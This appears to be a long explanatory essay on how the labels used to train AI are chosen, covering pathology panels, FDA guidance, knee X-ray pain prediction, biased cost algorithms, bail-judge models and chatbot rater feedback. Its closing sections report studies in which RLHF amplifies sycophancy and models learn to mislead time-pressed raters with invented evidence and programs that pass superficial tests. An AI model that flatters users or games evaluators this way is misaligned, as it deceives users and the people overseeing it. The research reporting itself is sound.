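In adjudication, labellers discuss the cases they disagree about, or a senior colleague decides. This can catch slips that a vote would miss. However, if developers keep only the final label, a guess the labellers agreed on looks the same as an obvious diagnosis.

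Adamson and Welch propose keeping the disagreement by having a varied panel of pathologists sort cases into three categories: all call it cancer, all call it not cancer, or they disagree. Patients whose pathologists disagree might then be able to choose less invasive treatment. How many cases fall into this category would depend on the size of the panel. If each pathologist independently departs from the usual reading in one case out of ten, three pathologists will all give the usual reading 73 per cent of the time, but eight will do so only 43 per cent of the time. The panel also couldn't identify a harmless tumour that every pathologist calls cancer.

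When information is missing, more evidence is needed about each patient. For melanoma, *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* suggests comparing the slide with photographs of the skin, taking additional samples and using molecular tests. For scans, biopsies can provide the extra evidence. In *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, models trained on radiologists' labels missed some prostate cancers and underestimated the extent of others, compared with models trained on other labels, including pathology labels.

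But doctors order biopsies only for patients they already suspect of having cancer. Up to 12 per cent of breast cancers in the United States go unnoticed on the first mammogram, and developers mislabel those cancers if they treat everyone without a biopsy as healthy. One of the hospital managers thought discovering such errors would take at least a year. The ultrasound tool's one-year follow-up was therefore a better check than the three months the hospital allowed in its own pilot.

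None of these methods shows whether a cancer would have harmed the patient. That requires data on patients' outcomes, and even years of follow-up may not be enough, because nobody can observe what a tumour would have done once a surgeon has removed it. Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis across a population more easily than they can identify which patients were overdiagnosed. *Lost in digitization*, a systematic review of digital pathology, recommends randomised studies that measure outcomes relevant to patients. For other conditions, outcomes are easier to measure and developers can train on them directly, as researchers have done with patients' reports of knee pain.

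Expert opinion is still a common substitute for a gold standard. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (2025) explains that "ground truth" is often used in place of a gold standard, which would require long follow-up, molecular testing and clinical outcomes.

### What US regulators now ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says what developers should report about labels in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It uses the term "reference standard" for the "best available representative truth" about each patient's condition. Developers should explain how they established this standard, how uncertain it is, and how they handled unclear or missing results.

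If the standard comes from clinicians, the FDA also asks for

- the instructions they followed and the data they saw
- how many there were and what qualifications they had
- how the developer combined their answers, and whether they worked without seeing each other's
- how much they varied, both between clinicians and when the same clinician repeated a case, where applicable.

The developer should also assess whether that variation is within commonly accepted limits, and tell users what expertise went into the reference standard. A developer who did this would have answered many of the hospital managers' questions. A reviewer would have learned, for example, that the radiologists had not seen earlier mammograms.

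The draft is weaker on patient outcomes. Evidence from current medical and regulatory practice should support the reference standard, which may be based on clinicians' opinions. Developers should report the clinicians' qualifications, but the draft does not call for a test of their accuracy. A developer could therefore satisfy it with well-documented labels from experts whose judgments nobody has compared with patient outcomes, though reviewers would have a reason to ask about this because developers should also describe uncertainty.

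The recommendations are not binding. The FDA put the final version on the lower-priority of its two lists for the 2026 fiscal year. In October 2026 it again included AI guidance in its plans for the following year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

Devices built on generative AI, such as chatbots that advise patients, are harder to test because they accept almost any question and can answer in many ways. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating them. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to assess them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with tests of knowledge, safety and communication and then under realistic clinical conditions. The options for the second stage include past patients' data, clinician review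 and, where necessary, a prospective study. Clinician review would again measure agreement with experts. Past patients' data could provide a stronger test, but only if the developer compares the device's answers with what happened to the patients, not just with the diagnoses in their files.

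## Knee X-rays: training on patients' pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Developers of software for knee X-rays can train it to reproduce the grade a radiologist gives the image or to predict the pain the patient reports. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues trained a neural network to predict reported pain. Its predictions accounted for far more of the difference in pain between Black and other patients than the radiologists' grades did.

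Outcomes can also be bad targets. A hospital algorithm that predicted medical costs underestimated how ill Black patients were, and bail records contain no outcome for anyone the judge kept in jail.

### The Kellgren–Lawrence grade

In osteoarthritis, the cartilage of a joint wears away and the bone around it changes. Radiologists usually grade the severity of the disease from 0 to 4 on a scale that Kellgren and Lawrence introduced in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (1957). The two had been studying rheumatism among coal miners in north-west England, according to *Omega-3 Supplementation and Its Effects on Osteoarthritis*. *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis* gives the original definitions, in which grade 2 means definite bony spurs, grade 3 adds definite narrowing of the space between the bones, and grade 4 means large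 spurs, marked narrowing and deformed bone ends.

Kellgren and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.83 between different observers' readings of the knee, but later studies have found anything from poor to substantial agreement. The Société Française de Rhumatologie describes the scale as anatomical and unrelated to symptoms. Many people with a low grade are in pain, and many with visible damage have little or no pain. The grade still matters for treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement.

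Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation, makes the same damage hurt more. Another is that Black patients' knees have physical problems that the grade doesn't record, which is plausible because the scale was developed on white British patients. The right treatment depends on the explanation, since surgery and physiotherapy can help only if the cause is in the knee.

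### A network trained on reported pain

Pierson and colleagues used records of 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had X-rays at the start of the study and at up to four yearly follow-ups. They also answered a questionnaire about pain in each knee, scored from 0 (worst) to 100. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average, and 58 per cent of their scores counted as severe pain, compared with 38 per cent for all patients.

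The researchers trained a neural network on the X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295. It received only the image, and its main task was to predict the pain score. It also had to predict 19 readings that radiologists had made of the same image, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. For each image, training reduced the quantity

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ · Σ (reading − predicted reading)²

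where λ sets how much the radiologists' readings count. The researchers chose λ, along with the network's other settings, by how well the network predicted pain. The experts' judgments therefore helped the network learn what to look for in an X-ray, but patients' reports determined how it used what it found. Einhorn had combined the two in a similar way when he used survival records to weight pathologists' ratings of single features.

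To find out how much of the racial gap in pain each measure explained, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted pain from a patient's race and the severity of the disease. The coefficient on race is the gap that remains between patients with equally severe disease. They ran the regression once with the grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction, and did the same for the gaps by income and education.

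| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below $50,000 and others | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologist's grade accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43 per cent. The comparison was fair because the researchers had first converted each grade into the pain score that best fitted it among the training patients. In a regression that included both measures, the grade added no significant information about pain.

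The radiologists had therefore missed something in the images. The network's predictions were as strongly related to pain after the researchers adjusted for all 19 of the radiologists' readings, so it wasn't just reweighting features they already recorded, though nobody knows which features it used. The age of the scale wasn't the only problem either. For the patients who also had MRI scans, radiologists' readings of those scans accounted for only 2 per cent of the racial gap, while the network's predictions accounted for 52 per cent. In the lens model, an analyst who can use only the features on the experts' list will underestimate R_e, the predictability of pain from the image.

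### How much of the pain is in the knee?

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, presented the study as an attempt to settle "definitively" whether the extra pain came from outside the knee. The evidence is good but doesn't settle the question. A network might learn to recognise from an X-ray that a patient is Black, and predict more pain for that reason. Adjusting for its predictions would then shrink the racial gap in pain even if the network had found no source of pain in the knee. The researchers showed that the predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, income and education. The network must therefore have learned more than race, but some of the 43 per cent could still come from its recognising race.

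To get a more cautious figure, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't have learned to associate signs of being Black with pain. The retrained network still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. Some of the difference may come from recognising race, and some from painful conditions that are rarer in white patients and that the retrained network saw too few examples of to learn.

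The network's predictions also helped forecast later pain. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose predictions were one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up. A passing mood on the day of the questionnaire couldn't produce that result.

Still, the network explained only 16 per cent of the variance in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the grade, and more than half of the racial gap remained. The researchers calculated that using its predictions instead of the grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11 to 22 per cent. They had no data on whether surgery would help those patients.

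### Medical costs as a stand-in for need

Pain reports were a good target because the researchers wanted to explain pain. Hospitals that want to find patients who need extra care have no equally direct measure of need. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and they use commercial algorithms to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of them using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

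The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, and no expert's opinion, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But the Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood test results and blood pressure readings.

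The reason is that Black patients' care costs $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poorer access to care, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. If, for example, each additional condition adds $2,000 to a patient's costs and one group costs $1,800 less at the same level of illness, a patient in that group will have 0.9 more conditions (1,800/2,000) than a patient in the other group with the same predicted costs. A more accurate prediction of costs wouldn't remove this difference. Leaving out race didn't remove it either, probably because the claims data included patients' past costs, which were lower for Black patients.

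Of the patients the algorithm automatically identified, 17.7 per cent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by swapping the healthiest white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, stopping when the next two to be swapped were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the actual number of conditions each patient had, which a real algorithm would have to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the target, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

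| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. When the target combined health and costs, the number of extra chronic conditions Black patients had compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

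The number of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than cost is, but it may still be too low for people who see doctors less often, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. The count also measures how ill someone is, whereas the hospital wanted to know which patients the programme would help most, and those aren't necessarily the sickest.

A model trained to imitate doctors' enrolment decisions would have kept most of the bias. Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, and 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors weren't solely responsible for the result.

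### Outcomes that exist only for released defendants

In the US, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision is supposed to depend only on what the defendant would do if released. In New York State, judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2018) compared judges with a model trained on whether defendants failed to appear. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

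Judges had released 73.6 per cent of these defendants, of whom 15.2 per cent missed a court date. Nobody can know whether the rest would have missed one, because they were in jail. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a past decision determines which cases have an outcome. If none of the jailed defendants would have missed a date, the rate for all defendants would be 0.736 × 0.152, or 11 per cent. If all of them would have, it would be 38 per cent. More records of released defendants wouldn't narrow that range.

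A model trained on released defendants can make mistakes if judges use information the model doesn't have. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who never release a young defendant with a gang tattoo. If the records don't mention tattoos, the model learns how often young people without tattoos miss court and applies that rate to all young people. It would then recommend releasing some of the defendants whom the judges were right to detain.

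The researchers' best answer was a comparison that didn't require guessing about anyone in jail. At a given courthouse and time, which judge heard a case was close to random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent. The researchers knew the outcomes for the people these judges had released, so they could work out what would have happened if the judges had also jailed the ones the model considered riskiest. They added enough of these people to match the jailing rate of a stricter group of judges, and then compared the number of missed court dates.

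The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed an additional 6.6 per cent of defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. Jailing the same number according to the model's risk ranking would have reduced them by 20.1 per cent. Under that ranking, all the additional detainees could have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third of the additional people these judges jailed were in that group.

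This method would overstate the model's performance if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, because it started from their decisions. The researchers tested this by training a model only on people those judges had released and applying it to people released by stricter judges. The predictions were accurate for that group too, so the lenient judges don't seem to have been unusually good at spotting danger.

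If the model made every decision, it would release some people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers had to guess how these people would have behaved, and assumed they would have acted like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the model could reduce missed court dates by about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed dates. The researchers then tried a much harsher assumption, that every defendant detained by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The model still achieved 58 per cent of the earlier reduction in missed dates, or 44 per cent of the earlier reduction in jailing. These simulations assume that judges always follow the model, so they don't show what would happen in a real court.

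### A model of the bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on the judges' own decisions, without using any outcomes. This is judgmental bootstrapping with a more flexible model than Goldberg's regressions. They again started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, and selected for jail those the model predicted a judge was most likely to jail. The table compares the results with those of the second most lenient fifth of judges.

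| Who chooses the additional detainees | Fall in missed court dates when jailing an additional 6.6% of defendants | Additional jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| Model of the judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7% |
| Model of defendants' outcomes | 20.1% | 2.8% |

The model of the judges did better than the judges themselves, although they had much information that it lacked, such as how a defendant behaved in court. The researchers conclude that this extra information, or perhaps the judge's mood, mostly added noise to the decisions. Averaging across judges doesn't fully explain the result, because models of individual judges with at least 5,000 cases also did better than the judges' actual decisions.

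Unlike most tests of bootstrapping, this one compared the model of the judges with a model trained on outcomes for a very large number of cases. The model of the judges achieved between a third and a half of the improvement of the model trained on outcomes. Bootstrapping could help here because the bail judges' decisions already had some validity. They released over 90 per cent of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the riskier ones.

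The judges' inconsistency was also useful to the researchers, who could observe outcomes for people released by lenient judges whom stricter judges would have detained. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) makes a similar argument about screening job applicants. An algorithm trained on past human decisions can remove the biases in those decisions only if they were noisy enough to let through some applicants whom a consistently biased screener would have rejected. Otherwise the algorithm reproduces the biases or makes them worse.

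Later work on New York's bail judges supports a narrower version of the finding. Courthouse News reported in 2024 on a study in which Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The other judges may also predict poorly, since the estimate is a minimum.

### Which errors does a model learn?

Judgments and outcomes are both measurements of something else, and either can be wrong. Call the target Z, the quantity that matters T, and the difference between them u, so that Z = T + u. A flexible model trained on enough cases learns the average value of Z for each combination of cues x:

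E[Z | x] = E[T | x] + E[u | x]

If the errors are unrelated to the cues, the last term is the same for every case and doesn't affect how the model ranks cases. If the errors vary with the cues, the model learns them too. Selective labels add another problem, because the model learns E[Z | x, released], which may differ from the average for all defendants with the same cues.

A patient's mood when answering a questionnaire makes the pain score less precise, but mood is unlikely to show in an X-ray, so its effect should average out. The radiologist's grade has less random error, but if T is pain, the grade's errors depend on what is in the image. A network trained on the grade would learn to count spurs that don't hurt and ignore painful features the scale leaves out. The errors in medical costs also vary with the cues, because a history of low spending can mean good health or poor access to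 care.

Researchers therefore need to argue that an outcome measures the right thing, just as they do for an expert's judgment. For missed court dates, they can argue that judges are supposed to predict them under New York law, although someone who misses a date because of illness hasn't fled. Arrest for a new crime is harder to defend as a measure of crime, because it also depends on whom the police watch. The argument is most convincing when researchers can check the target against another measurement, as Pierson's team did with later pain and Obermeyer's team did with blood tests.

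The same target can also be good for one purpose and bad for another. Costs are the right target for an insurer setting its budget, and the Kellgren–Lawrence grade may be a good one for software that describes changes in bone. Developers often choose a target because it is easy to get. According to National Academies slides on Pierson's study, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays linked to patients' pain are much harder to find. Researchers still build software to assign the grade, as Choi, Jeong and colleagues did in *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade* (2025). In February 2026, *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* still described the grade as the standard for assessing the disease.

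## Chatbot raters who cannot check the answers

Courts record who missed a hearing, but nobody keeps a comparable record of whether a chatbot's answers were right, so developers collect users' votes or pay people to compare answers. These raters often lack the time or knowledge to check the answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. From many such comparisons, developers fit a reward model that gives every answer a score r. The difference between two scores is meant to predict how often raters will prefer one answer to the other:

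P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 makes it 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 makes it 95 per cent. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the quantity that developers minimise when they fit it, which for each comparison is

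log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The reward model's training loss on a pair of answers is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and large when the rejected answer scores far higher. It does not depend on whether the chosen answer was correct. Because only the difference between the scores matters, the model can be trained on two wrong answers as readily as on any other pair, and it learns to score the more appealing one higher.

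Suppose that answer A is worse than answer B in quality by 1 but better in style by 2, and that raters count a unit of style as 0.8 units of quality. The difference they perceive is −1 + 0.8 × 2 = +0.6, so about 65 per cent of them prefer the worse answer. If they had judged quality alone, 27 per cent would have preferred it. With 100 votes on this pair, a developer could estimate that roughly 55 to 74 per cent of raters prefer A. With 10,000 votes, the estimate would be 64 to 66 per cent. More data therefore makes the estimate more precise, but the reward model still ranks A above B. In practice each pair gets few votes, but a neural network that estimates r from the text learns from many different pairs to count a unit of style as 0.8 units of quality.

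### Training against the reward

Developers can use the reward in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Iowa's corn exhibitors did much the same when they sorted through 50,000 ears for the sample that the judges would like best. In reinforcement learning, developers change the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually try to maximise

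average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original chatbot

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have changed. β sets how strongly the training favors answers with a high r. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

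If the original chatbot gives answers A and B equally often, training has the following effect.

| Strength of training, β | Share of answer A, the worse one | Share of A if raters had judged quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 27% |
| 3 | 86% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | less than 0.01% |

A model that only predicts the raters' choices repeats their mistakes as often as they make them. If 65 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, training the chatbot on their judgments makes it give that answer almost every time. This happens even when the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, so it is a separate problem from a reward model that wrongly scores longer answers as more thorough.

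A flawed reward doesn't always lower quality, however. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that when training is weak, the average of any feature of the answers changes by about β times the covariance between that feature and the reward, measured on the original chatbot's answers. With the reward from the example, this gives

change in average quality ≈ β × [Var(quality) + 0.8 × Cov(quality, style)]

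If style and quality are unrelated across the chatbot's answers, the covariance is zero and training improves both. Training lowers quality only if the more stylish answers are sufficiently worse, as they are when A and B are the only choices. If all of the chatbot's answers to a question are about equally good, training will mostly change the style.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an earlier analysis of preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Under the formula above, the growth in sycophancy is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the original chatbot agrees with the mistake. If the gap in reward is the same, a chatbot that agrees half the time therefore changes about 25 times as much as one that agrees 1 per cent of the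 time. When Shapira and colleagues measured actual reward models, they found many prompts on which agreeing with the mistake scored higher on average than correcting it.

Average scores can also be misleading when training is strong. Because the weight e^(βr) grows quickly, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can dominate even if most agreeable answers score badly. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. But developers have to know about a bias before they can penalise it, and to measure this one, they need prompts containing beliefs they know to be false.

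### Assertive answers and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much raters' scores depend on factual errors and whether a confident tone hides those errors. They paid online crowdworkers to judge 900 responses, mostly written by chatbots, to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A second group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error.

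The researchers then regressed the scores on the errors, which is the same method as policy capturing. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the request counted for much less. A rater notices a refusal at once but has to look for a factual error. The second group also missed many of the factual errors when marking, which may partly explain their low weight.

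The instructions told the second group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned 60p for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical rater must have spent less than three minutes on a pair. They marked more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately attached to the wrong request, although a mismatched request doesn't make a statement false. Apparently a bad overall impression made raters expect other faults.

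In a second experiment, the researchers told the chatbots to write in a particular tone and hid this instruction from the raters. They also checked about 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone the chatbot was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
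| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. A reward model trained on their judgments would have learned to favour the tone with the most errors.

The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked about 60 answers for each of five instructions, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent could easily be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. They suggest the cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers' tendency to miss errors is much clearer than the exact effect of tone.

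Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked for Cohere, whose model was the most "humble" in this comparison.

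### Raters with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models against imitations of human judgment, whereas Hosking and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their raters' judgments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues chose tasks with known answers to measure approval and correctness separately.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people who had read the passage without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with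 programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Each problem came with a set of tests, 34 on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained one model against a general reward model, fitted to users' votes on a public chatbot site, and another against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of this task. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a third reward model. Raters in a pilot study mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

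| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

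Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the reading questions, the raters did only slightly better than chance at first, and worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. They were trying at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

The trained models had become better at passing raters' checks. They invented more plausible evidence and no longer argued for one answer before switching to the other. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the official tests, while the original model's passed 58 per cent. The rater caught the mistake in the original model's program but accepted the trained model's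 program after it passed every test the rater wrote.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Those models became more accurate and misled raters much less, while approval rose slightly or fell. This suggests that the reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a problem in the code that seriously weakens the results for the reading questions. The software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. When they repeated the training with the general reward, the model learned to give the same letter almost every time. In lens model terms, R_e was close to zero for both the model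 and its judge. The model couldn't improve its accuracy, so it could raise its reward only by writing more convincing arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, although the reward was still a general one learned from human preferences. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from seeing the passage.

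Wen and colleagues replied that human evaluators realistically have limited information. That fairly describes a rater with three minutes, but a developer would normally let the chatbot read the text it has to answer questions about. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading chatbots. It is better evidence of what happens when neither the chatbot nor the reward model can tell which answer is right, as could also happen with questions too hard for both.

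Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human raters, so nobody knows whether the corrected model would have misled the raters. They also didn't retrain the programming model. The software had also cut off some of the programming problems, but only about a third, so the programming result is less doubtful.

### Students that exceed their teachers

The main counterargument is that a model can be better than the labels it learns from. A chatbot learns a great deal from ordinary text before it is trained on ratings, so imperfect labels may be enough to show it which task to apply that knowledge to.

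Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human raters. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how good it could be. Their measure of success is

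share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (larger model trained on correct answers − teacher)

In one image recognition task, the teacher was right 56.6 per cent of the time. The student, a larger model trained on the teacher's labels, was right 64.2 per cent of the time, and the same larger model trained on correct labels was right 74.9 per cent of the time. The student therefore recovered 42 per cent of the gap between the teacher and the model trained on correct labels (7.6 of 18.3 percentage points).

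| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which answer ChatGPT's raters preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students did better than their teachers in almost every comparison, which is a good reason not to assume that a model can be no better than its raters. But the result was weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Human raters had chosen the "correct" answers in that task, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the student could recover human preferences from a teacher that imitated them poorly.

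Whether the student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. Random errors average out, but the student can learn errors that follow a pattern, such as getting long questions wrong.

Burns and colleagues compared errors that the student could reproduce exactly with random errors, at the same overall error rate. The student hardly improved on the teacher when the errors were reproducible, but became much more accurate than its labels when they were random. When the researchers added random errors to the labels of an easily copied teacher, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy. The regression used in judgmental bootstrapping likewise removes a judge's random errors and keeps the systematic ones. A large language model may have other knowledge that could correct the systematic errors, but the regression does not.

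Longer training can undo the benefit. On the reward modelling task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained in this simple way on unlimited data would imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that the student is limited mainly by the quality of its teacher and by overtraining on the teacher's labels. Stopping training at the best moment would help, but Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by checking the student against correct answers.

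They had more success with a method that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. But none of their methods worked on every task. A developer without correct answers also can't tell whether a student that disagrees with its teacher is right.

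Models may copy human raters' errors more easily than a small model's errors. The larger students in these experiments were surprisingly bad at reproducing their teachers' mistakes, perhaps because their earlier training had not prepared them to do so. But chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say. A reward model should easily learn an error such as a preference for assertive answers, because tone is visible in the text and many raters share the preference.

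### Answers that a computer can check

Developers can do without raters where a computer can check the answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in mathematics and programming. Software compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs a program against a set of tests, and the result is the reward. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 became strong in both fields with the help of such training. These checks are the counterpart of Iowa's yield tests, but they are much cheaper because a computer can score huge numbers of attempts without anyone reading them.

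An automatic check still has to test the right thing. The programming reward in Wen's experiment was also automatic, and it rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. Training with it produced programs that satisfied hurried raters but were hardly more often correct. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in such a reward as a mistake in specifying the check, which a developer can correct by adding tests. A developer can't correct a learned reward as directly, because its bias comes from the raters.

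Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated tasks with several acceptable outcomes among those that still lack a reliable check. For these, developers use reward models, rubrics or a second language model as the judge, all of which depend on human judgments at some point. Some researchers instead reward answers that the model gives repeatedly or confidently, which replaces validity with reliability. Hiring specialists does not guarantee a clear target either, since psychiatrists can disagree about how a chatbot should reply to someone in distress.

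Longer tasks are harder for raters to check. A person can compare two short answers in a few minutes, but checking hours of an agent's work may take far longer, and on the hardest tasks even experts may need another model's help to find the errors.

### Do better reward models make better chatbots?

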